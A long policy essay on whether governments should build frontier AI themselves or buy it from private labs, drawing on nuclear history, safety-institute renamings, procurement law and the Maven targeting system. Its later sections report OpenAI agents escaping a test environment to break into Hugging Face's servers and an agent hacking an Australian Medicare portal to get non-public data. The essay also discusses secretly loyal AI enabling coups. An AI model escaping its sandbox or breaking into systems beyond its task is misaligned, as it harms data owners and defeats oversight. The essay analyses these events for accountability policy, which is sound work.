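It's hard to tell whether government contracts have shifted any lab's research. Anthropic trained special models for national security users, and companies have presumably moved staff onto military projects. But this is product work, and the resources for it could have come from anywhere in the company. Showing displacement would require knowing how much staff time and computing went to safety research before and after a contract, which labs don't publish. A contract worth 0.15% of revenue seems unlikely to have changed a lab's research much.

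Government customers have also made suppliers more careful in some ways. Anthropic had to meet demanding security standards to get its clearance and cloud approvals. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it on a military system. A company with only commercial customers might have done less of this, or done it later.

Governments can also pay for safety work directly. The UK's AI Security Institute has given out more than £15 million in research grants, including some through its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers working on how to keep advanced AI under control. The institute isn't buying a product from these researchers, so it has no reason to want their standards lowered. But the sums are small. At the rate estimated earlier, a frontier developer spends £15 million (about $20 million) on research computing in roughly seven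 hours.

Governments can contribute knowledge that companies lack. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic couldn't easily have built this alone, because much of what makes a question dangerous is secret. In early March 2026, the agency followed the president's order and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It isn't clear whether these covered the filter, but a blacklist this broad can easily interrupt cooperation on safety that the government wants.

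A purchasing contract could also include money for safety. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had a combined ceiling of $800 million. Setting aside 5% for independent testing and research would have provided up to $40 million, about twice what the British institute has given out in grants.

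## Would a state developer put safety first?

A state developer would escape some of the pressures that lead companies to cut corners, but it would face others from government. The nuclear programme, the closest American precedent, had no shareholders but still hid serious dangers from the public for decades.

There are reasonable arguments that a state developer would be safer, though. It would have no investors demanding growth and no products to launch, so it wouldn't shorten tests to beat a rival to market. Its managers could stop a project without risking bankruptcy. Intelligence agencies could help it protect its model weights, which are all a thief needs to copy a model. Because it would have nothing to sell, it could also publish safety research that a company might keep secret.

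Barnett and Scher accept some of this. Their comparison of strategies lists a "centralized ability to implement safeguards" among the advantages of a US national project. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under light regulation of private labs. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both, and they think a national project is more likely to lead to war or lasting authoritarian rule. They may overstate these dangers for a state laboratory that isn't racing for global control.

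### What happened to the safety institutes?

AISI and CAISI both had "Safety" in their names until 2025. They only test models, but their history gives some idea of how stable a government's commitment to safety is.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

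The institute's stated aim in November 2023 covered everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle was therefore not quite right to tell MPs that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", as quoted in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Nor was Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

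However, the institute continued its research on losing control of AI. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves", and five months later the institute launched its Alignment Project. Its technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024 to over 100 in October 2026, the figure Narayan gave. It still publishes test results. It isn't clear how much work on bias the institute gave up, but its work on extreme risks has expanded.

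The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the reform as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and MeriTalk quotes him promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would still evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but Lutnick also told it to guard against burdensome regulation by other countries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It also became industry's main government contact for testing, according to its parent agency, NIST (2025). So one small office had to assess the industry's products while also opposing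 burdensome regulation of them abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

Later events mostly support Carvao, although the name had little to do with them. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November the office had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, according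 to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Some work still comes out through partners. In October the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks it had developed with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

Neither renaming needed a vote in the legislature. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the mandate harder to change, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the White House from pressuring the staff. A state developer would be a much more tempting target for such pressure than a testing office, because its models would be worth far more to whoever directed them.

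### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the bomb programme from the Army. In 1954 it also made the commission responsible for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and for regulating the safety of those stations.

The commission sometimes withheld its own safety findings to protect the industry. In 1957 it published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Brookhaven repeated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors that companies were planning, and estimated that the worst case could kill as many as 45,000. The commission did not release the new figures until 1973. Such an accident was very unlikely, since nearly every safeguard would have to fail, but a regulator that didn't also promote the industry would have had less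 reason to hide the estimate.

Promotion also affected what the commission researched. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped from a small model reactor without reaching the core. The model was too small to prove that a full-size reactor would fail, but the results raised doubts about the main protection against a meltdown. The division that controlled the budget for reactor safety research was more interested in developing a new type, the breeder, than in studying the reactors that companies were already building. At hearings that began in 1972, experts from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules.

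The commission's safety staff did win some arguments. In 1964 they objected to a reactor near an earthquake fault at Bodega Bay in California, and the power company dropped it. No member of the public is known to have died in an accident at a commercial reactor while the commission was in charge. Still, the commission's handling of safety was bad enough that Congress split the agency in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, while another agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over research and weapons.

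If a state AI laboratory's own managers decided whether its models were safe enough, the laboratory would repeat the commission's mistake. A government could avoid that by giving the decision to a separate body, though that body and the laboratory might still answer to the same minister.

### The weapons sites

The new regulator had authority over commercial reactors but not over the sites that made bombs, which largely continued to oversee themselves. Those sites have a worse safety record than commercial reactors, and they are the better comparison for an AI laboratory working on national security.

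In December 1949, operators at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine as part of an experiment in detecting Soviet plutonium plants. They normally let used fuel cool for about 90 days before processing it, but they let this batch cool for only 16. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the fuel contained about 600 times as much of it as usual. Roughly 8,000 curies escaped, hundreds of times as much as in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. People living nearby didn't find out until 1986.

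The US nuclear weapons programme kept safety research secret as well as weapons work. Between 1945 and 1947, its doctors injected 18 people with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent, partly to learn how much exposure nuclear workers could tolerate. In April 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. This seriously weakens the claim that a state AI developer would publish freely. It would have no commercial secrets to protect, but unlike a company, it could classify embarrassing results.

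Some of this reflects the period, when private chemical companies were also polluting rivers and hiding it. Contractors ran the weapons sites day to day, but the government owned the sites and set the production targets. Conditions improved mainly when outsiders got involved. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, and in 1992 its operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

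In 1988 Congress also created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can recommend changes at these sites but can't order them. In 2011 the board found that managers on a waste treatment project at Hanford were discouraging staff from reporting safety problems. A contractor had removed Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer, from that project in 2010 after he raised concerns about its design. He later received a $4.1 million settlement.

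There is better evidence that a state developer could survive a halt in its work. In 2013 the director of Los Alamos stopped most work at the only American facility equipped to make plutonium bomb cores, because of lapses in preventing accidental chain reactions. The facility took about three years to resume full operations. A company would have found that very hard to survive, but Los Alamos had no rival to lose customers to.

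A state-run frontier AI laboratory might feel pressure not to pause, because it would have foreign rivals. Governments also set themselves deadlines. In January 1986, NASA had a flight schedule to keep, even though it had no investors. It launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had advised against flying in such cold weather, and all seven crew members died.

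### What would a single national project change?

A government that builds frontier AI might go further and merge the private labs into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. It concludes that merging is probably harmful on balance, but that nobody should be confident either way.

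Merging the labs into one project would very likely reduce racing between them. The benefit may be modest, because regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety when labs scrutinise each other's models or try to look more responsible. A merger could make a race with China either safer or more dangerous. Pooling all the chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to slow down.

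It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and closer help from the government, but it would attract more determined attackers, and a very large project could have more people and buildings to defend than several smaller ones. Forethought thinks merging projects is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them. Governments have failed to keep secrets before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and in 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, one of which helped to spread the WannaCry attack weeks later. A government could also help private labs with security, or require them to meet higher standards, without owning them.

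Forethought's main objection is that one project would concentrate power, in three ways:

- No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- The project and the government would become less independent of each other, because officials would have only one project to deal with.

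Forethought considers some safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or limiting the project's legal powers. It doubts these would be enough, because a powerful project could reverse them. Competition is a firmer check on a private company, because the company can't simply choose to end it.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), another Forethought paper, explains how this could end in a seizure of power. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out a coup. With sufficiently advanced AI, they could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to them. People running an AI project could also build systems secretly loyal to them, or keep to themselves the most powerful models for planning and cyber-attacks.

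When AI systems replace people, fewer people are left who might object to an illegal order or warn others about it. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 300 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI systems did the work of all but ten of them, that chance would fall to about 10%. This calculation is rough, because real refusals aren't independent and one person often can't stop an order alone.

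Some critics reply that this puts too much weight on coups and too little on AI that nobody controls. If each of five labs independently had a 10% chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single project. These numbers are only illustrative, because labs learn from each other's mistakes and a merged project might be more or less careful than the companies it replaced. Forethought's staff put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably prefer one project despite the danger of a coup.

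These arguments apply to a single project, not to state development in general. A state laboratory that competed with several companies would add a centre of power without removing any, and a private monopoly would have many of the same problems as a public one. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which is easier under contracting. Countries could also share control, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores, though mostly as work in progress.

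### Who could refuse an order?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned its model. A government laboratory would have no outside supplier that could refuse, so any refusal would have to come from its own staff.

The law gives some support to soldiers and officials who refuse orders. Soldiers must disobey plainly illegal orders, and officials can't lawfully be told to commit crimes. But an order to skip two weeks of testing would normally be legal, so this protection would do little for safety unless the legislature had made the tests compulsory.

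The British government has a procedure for orders that are lawful but unwise. If a department's most senior official thinks a spending decision is improper, poor value or unworkable, they must ask the minister for a written direction before going ahead. The minister can insist but then takes responsibility, and the department normally publishes the direction. A state laboratory's chief scientist could have a similar duty before releasing a model that had failed a test. A determined minister could still make a bad decision, but many people are more careful when they have to sign their name to one.

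Professional duty is weaker in AI than in medicine or law, because researchers have no licence to lose. They can still resign, and threatening to do so gives those who are hard to replace some power. But only one scientist is known to have quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before the first test. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany wasn't close to a bomb.

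The remaining option is whistleblowing. American law protects most federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but staff of the intelligence agencies have separate and generally weaker protections, and nobody may legally take classified information to the press. Whistleblowers could be fairly well protected at a laboratory that trained models for a health department. They would have much less protection at one that worked for the military or an intelligence agency, where mistakes might be more dangerous.

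### Are private labs any safer?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. On 9 October, after the three published a letter about their dismissal, the company called the matter a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

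The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

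OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it accuses them of mishandling, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a state laboratory would also dismiss people for leaking. But the researchers fear that the firings have discouraged others from raising concerns, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

The incident METR investigated is clearer evidence of commercial pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of new models during testing. Citing The New York Times, they said executives had defended the hurried testing as necessary to meet release dates. If that's true, it is the kind of decision that supporters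 of a state developer hope to avoid. OpenAI hasn't been fully open about the incidents either. In September, Casar (2026), the congressman who led the October letter, complained that it had failed to release logs he had asked for.

Private labs have also done things a safety-minded government would want. According to the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It let METR investigate, and METR published a detailed report. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in July calling for the ability to slow AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

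The dismissed researchers could also publish their letter, and members of Congress were asking OpenAI about it within a month. Tamosaitis could go public too, because much of the work at Hanford was no longer secret. Researchers at a classified AI laboratory might be prosecuted for publishing similar details, and most legislators might never see their evidence.

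## Who can hold each kind of developer to account?

In principle, a state laboratory answers to far more people than a company does. Legislators set its budget, auditors and inspectors can read its files, and journalists can request its documents. A company under contract owes the government only what the contract and the law require. But people who are harmed can usually sue a company more easily than a state, and secrecy can shut out most of the people who are supposed to oversee a state laboratory.

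Four questions help to compare the routes: who decides what the developer does, who can see what it did, who can stop it, and who pays for any harm.

### Watching a state laboratory

A minister or agency head would decide what a state laboratory does, within the law and the budget. Legislators would have strong power to stop it because they control the budget, and a frontier laboratory would need tens of billions of dollars every year. But they can only control spending they can find. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has counted at least $75 billion that the Pentagon has allocated to AI-driven programmes since 2016, and thinks the true total could be far larger. Secret programmes are even harder to track. When Congress was funding the Manhattan Project, very few members knew what it was for.

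Audit offices check how agencies spend public money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan for linking sensors and weapons across the armed forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The GAO can recommend changes but can't order them.

Inspectors general do similar work inside individual agencies. In June 2026, the Veterans Affairs inspector general found that the department had failed to classify its chatbot, VA GPT, as a high-impact system because its leaders wrongly compared chatbots to search engines. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) also describes a May report that criticised the Department of Agriculture's controls on AI. An inspector general could examine a state laboratory in the same way. However,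 the president can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

Freedom of information laws allow some outside scrutiny. The American law covers federal agencies but not companies, so a journalist could use it to request a state laboratory's test results, though the laboratory could withhold classified material and many internal discussions. The journalist could request a company's documents only if an agency held copies, and the agency could still refuse to release trade secrets.

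Courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", as they did with part of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. But someone with a legal right to sue has to know about the decision first. If a state laboratory quietly shortened its safety tests, probably nobody outside would find out in time. Even if someone did, a judge might think the law left the matter to the agency.

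Classification weakens nearly all of these checks. In 1948 an American bomber carrying secret equipment crashed, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to release the accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted its claim of secrecy. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. A government could make the same claim to keep a state laboratory's accident reports out of court.

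Victims also face the state's immunity from suit. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim compensation for negligence by federal employees, but it excludes policy judgements, wartime combat and harm suffered abroad. In 1984 a judge found the government liable for some cancers among people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. An appeals court reversed this in 1987 because it considered the safety decisions to be policy judgements. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, nearly four decades after the tests began. People harmed by a state laboratory's decision to release a model might also have to wait for Congress to compensate them.

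### What the government gets when it buys

An agency that buys AI as a commercial product gets few rights to inspect it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software* (2026), sellers of commercial software generally don't have to hand over technical information that other customers don't receive, and the government has only the rights stated in the licence. Washington Technology explains that agencies ordering through the government's central purchasing schedule inherit the terms that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated and can rarely change them.

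Relying on a private lab's model can make it harder for the government to justify its own decisions. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem in Notice & Comment, discusses SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini. Officials used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations, and staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to explain why in writing. A court reviewing the resulting rules might want to know whether the model had relied on improper factors, but commercial purchasing rules give an agency little power to make a company disclose training data, model weights or logs. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to buy such tools through the slower, negotiated process in Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An in-house model would solve the disclosure problem, though nobody can fully explain a model's answers even with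 complete access to it.

Ordinary defence contracts give the government stronger audit rights. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* allows the Pentagon's audit agency to subpoena the records it is entitled to audit, and allows the GAO to examine records that directly pertain to most contracts awarded without sealed bids. Those records should show what the Pentagon paid for, but they may contain very little about how the company trained its model.

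The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, such as its 2025 deals with AI developers, leave ownership and data rights to negotiation. Those worth more than $5 million must let the GAO examine the parties' records. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* then limits that right in several ways:

- It doesn't apply to a company that has made no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the past year.
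- If a company's only government agreements in the past year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, the GAO can see only the types of record that those agreements opened.
- The Pentagon can waive the requirement in the public interest if it notifies Congress and the GAO first.
- Access ends three years after the final payment.

A start-up selling to the government for the first time could therefore avoid this audit completely. That makes sense for attracting new suppliers of products such as radios, but less sense for a company whose model will handle classified intelligence.

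In March 2026 the GSA proposed a clause that would give agencies much more power over AI contractors. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, contractors would grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose", which would override their own terms. The government would also own any custom changes to the system, LexBlog reports. Small firms would struggle to comply. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that would have to certify that its AI supplier complies with every provision, although it has no power to negotiate with that supplier. The clause would mainly give officials control over the vendor, and citizens would have no new way to find out how officials used that control.

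Contractors are easier to sue than the state because they have no general immunity. However, since 1988 American courts have protected military suppliers from some claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. This protection might not cover a standard commercial model, because the developer designed it for everyone. It is more likely to cover a special military version, and people harmed by that version could find that both the government and the company are immune.

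### Can a contract do the work of a law?

Procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman thinks the United States is relying on "regulation by contract" for questions that contracts can't settle, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. She points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within days, after a backlash from users and from employees at OpenAI and Google. Its chief executive announced the new terms by posting an internal memo on X.

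The amended agreement says that, consistent with applicable laws, OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". Much can depend on the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarise a foreign suspect's messages, and the summary includes a detailed profile of an American friend. The Pentagon could say that it hadn't intended to monitor the friend. Tillipman's main concern is that the government acts on its own interpretation of the law, and the company can object only afterwards.

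The remedies are also slow. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and ask for money later. Agreements known as "other transactions" don't include that process unless the parties negotiate one. A company could end the contract, but the misuse would already have happened, and the company might not be free to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

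She sees more promise in technical controls, such as OpenAI's filters, because they can block a use before it happens. But in his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models free from policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. So a developer with an effective filter might lose the contract.

Meanwhile, the government has been weakening its own oversight. Tillipman's *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the same strategy treats security approvals, testing and contracting procedures as obstacles and lets a new Barrier Removal Board waive them. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs have also shrunk the workforce that would judge whether a waiver was safe. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* cites a Brennan Center report that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and closed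 its centre for protecting civilians.

In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues that governments should use contracts to influence designs before companies build anything. A government could exclude bidders that don't meet legal requirements, give extra credit for systems that are easy to audit, and require a new legal review after each major update. This advice is useful to a buyer that wants to be careful, though Allenhöfer accepts that it can't replace legislation. Tillipman's argument is stronger when the buyer itself is the danger, because an agency won't reliably write or enforce terms that go against its own wishes.

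Building in-house wouldn't fix that, because a state laboratory that followed only its agency's internal policies would work under rules that the agency wrote, interpreted and could change on its own. Tillipman's argument for legislation applies about equally to building and contracting.

### Duties that don't depend on the customer

Some American states now regulate frontier developers directly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the first two laws below, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the third.

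| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

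Unlike purchasing contracts, these laws protect the public even when no government is the customer. The audits are probably the most valuable part, because they don't depend on the company noticing or admitting a problem. The fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Probably none of the three laws would apply to a federal laboratory. A state can't normally regulate the federal government without its consent, and the New York law covers developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which a public laboratory wouldn't have. States have limited power even over the contractors that run federal sites. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington law that made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford to get compensation for illnesses. If the US government built its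 own frontier model, Congress would have to write equivalent duties into federal law.

### Maven: public money, private ownership

The Maven Smart System combines military data on one map, suggests targets and lets commanders order strikes. Toh and Mullins (2026) explain in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers funded its development, but that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the American military and its allies. The U.S. Marine Corps announced in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) that it had bought one such licence for all Marines.

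The Pentagon decides how to use Maven. In March 2026 it made the system a "program of record", a formally approved programme with a place in the budget, which should make it easier for Congress to follow the spending. The Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for fiscal year 2027.

Ownership matters more when a government wants to change supplier. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a Maven order that the government awarded without competition because it believed only Palantir could provide the product. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that a later memo told agencies to find uses for Palantir's software without giving the justifications that such awards require. The government could have negotiated ownership or a permanent licence when it paid for the development. Now, if it stops paying for Maven,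 it loses a system that, according to CSIS, helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war.

Allies also worry that someone in the United States might switch off their version. According to Fox and Lion's *Palantir says NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink disruptions* (2026), a Palantir executive says neither the company nor the US government can do this to NATO's version. France and Germany opted out anyway, and France built its own system, Arcadia.

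Toh and Mullins want the Pentagon to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain important parts of its AI, especially the data systems, while still buying commercial technology. That seems right for Maven. The government could own the platform and its records without training a frontier model, and could change the models inside it when it wanted.

### Who was responsible for Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that the attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

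Officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review gave the most detailed account of the cause. They described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology, and said some personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit a school. Earlier reports had blamed outdated targeting data. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

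Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, though he wasn't part of the inquiry.

These accounts could all be true. If old data listed the school as a military building, Maven could have worked as designed and still recommended it as a target, and a hurried officer could have approved the strike without checking. Responsibility would then fall mainly on the people who maintained the data, approved the target and decided how much checking to require. If the software hid a warning or made the data look more recent than it was, Palantir would share the blame. Outsiders would need the review and the system's logs to tell which happened.

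In March, the Pentagon opened an investigation into the strike on a school in Iran, but it then delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

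Families in Minab are unlikely to win compensation in an American court, because the law on suing the government excludes claims over combat and over harm abroad. They could try suing Palantir, but American judges have blocked similar claims against contractors working closely with troops in combat.

The strike is weak evidence against contracting, because if the Pentagon had built Maven itself, it would still hold the evidence about the strike and could refuse to publish it. But using a contractor lets the Pentagon and the contractor blame each other while the public waits for an explanation.

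### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Before hacking the portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The agent reached four Australian government systems in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

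Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts released in parliament:

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI didn't record the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but hadn't told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The warning hadn't reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

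OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff read it almost 36 hours later and spent several days confirming the problem. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

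No purchasing contract could have helped much, because OpenAI wasn't doing this work for Australia. Only a general legal duty to report would have applied, and the American state laws don't suit this case well. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a breach like this might not count, and developers report to a California office instead of the victim. Even a 72-hour rule would have saved only 26 of the 92 days, because OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the breach. Requiring developers to monitor their agents during training and testing would have helped more.

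The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027. It is also investigating whether OpenAI broke existing law. It would have fewer options if the agent had belonged to another country's state laboratory, because foreign governments have broad immunity in court. A government running a secret project also might not have sent an email.

### Who answers for what?

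Responsibility depends on the kind of failure as well as on who built the model:

| What goes wrong | State laboratory | Private contractor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cuts its tests short | The agency head answers to the legislature | The company answers to regulators, and to the agency if the contract covers testing |
| An agency uses the model unlawfully | The agency answers in court | The agency still answers in court, and the company can object or withdraw |
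| The model harms an outsider | Taxpayers pay, unless immunity blocks the claim | The company pays, unless it shares the government's protection |
| Nobody reports an incident | Inspectors or whistleblowers have to find it | Auditors or whistleblowers have to find it, and the company may face a fine |

A government that contracts a private lab is still responsible for how it uses the model, but a second organisation, with its own lawyers and its own reasons to disclose little, is in charge of training and testing. A state laboratory has a clearer chain of command, but the people at the top can classify information about their own mistakes.

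Classified contracts combine the weaknesses of both routes. If a legislator asked for a model's test results, the agency could refuse on the grounds that they are the company's trade secret, and the company could refuse because they are classified. The GAO already employs people with security clearances, so Congress could give it a right to inspect the tests, logs and incident reports of any frontier model on a government network, whoever built it. The GAO would need to hire technical staff for these inspections, and it would compete for them with the labs it inspects.

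## Can the two routes be combined?

Many governments already build some AI and buy some. Britain gets models from American companies and tests them in a state institute, while the Genesis Mission runs companies' models alongside the US Energy Department's own. A government that wanted to combine the routes deliberately could test what it buys, set up a dedicated laboratory, form a partnership with companies, or own part or all of a company.

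### Testing in-house and buying the models

Britain comes closest to being an informed buyer, with AISI testing models that companies train. The leading labs voluntarily let AISI do this before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel them, and that giving it this power would require legislation.

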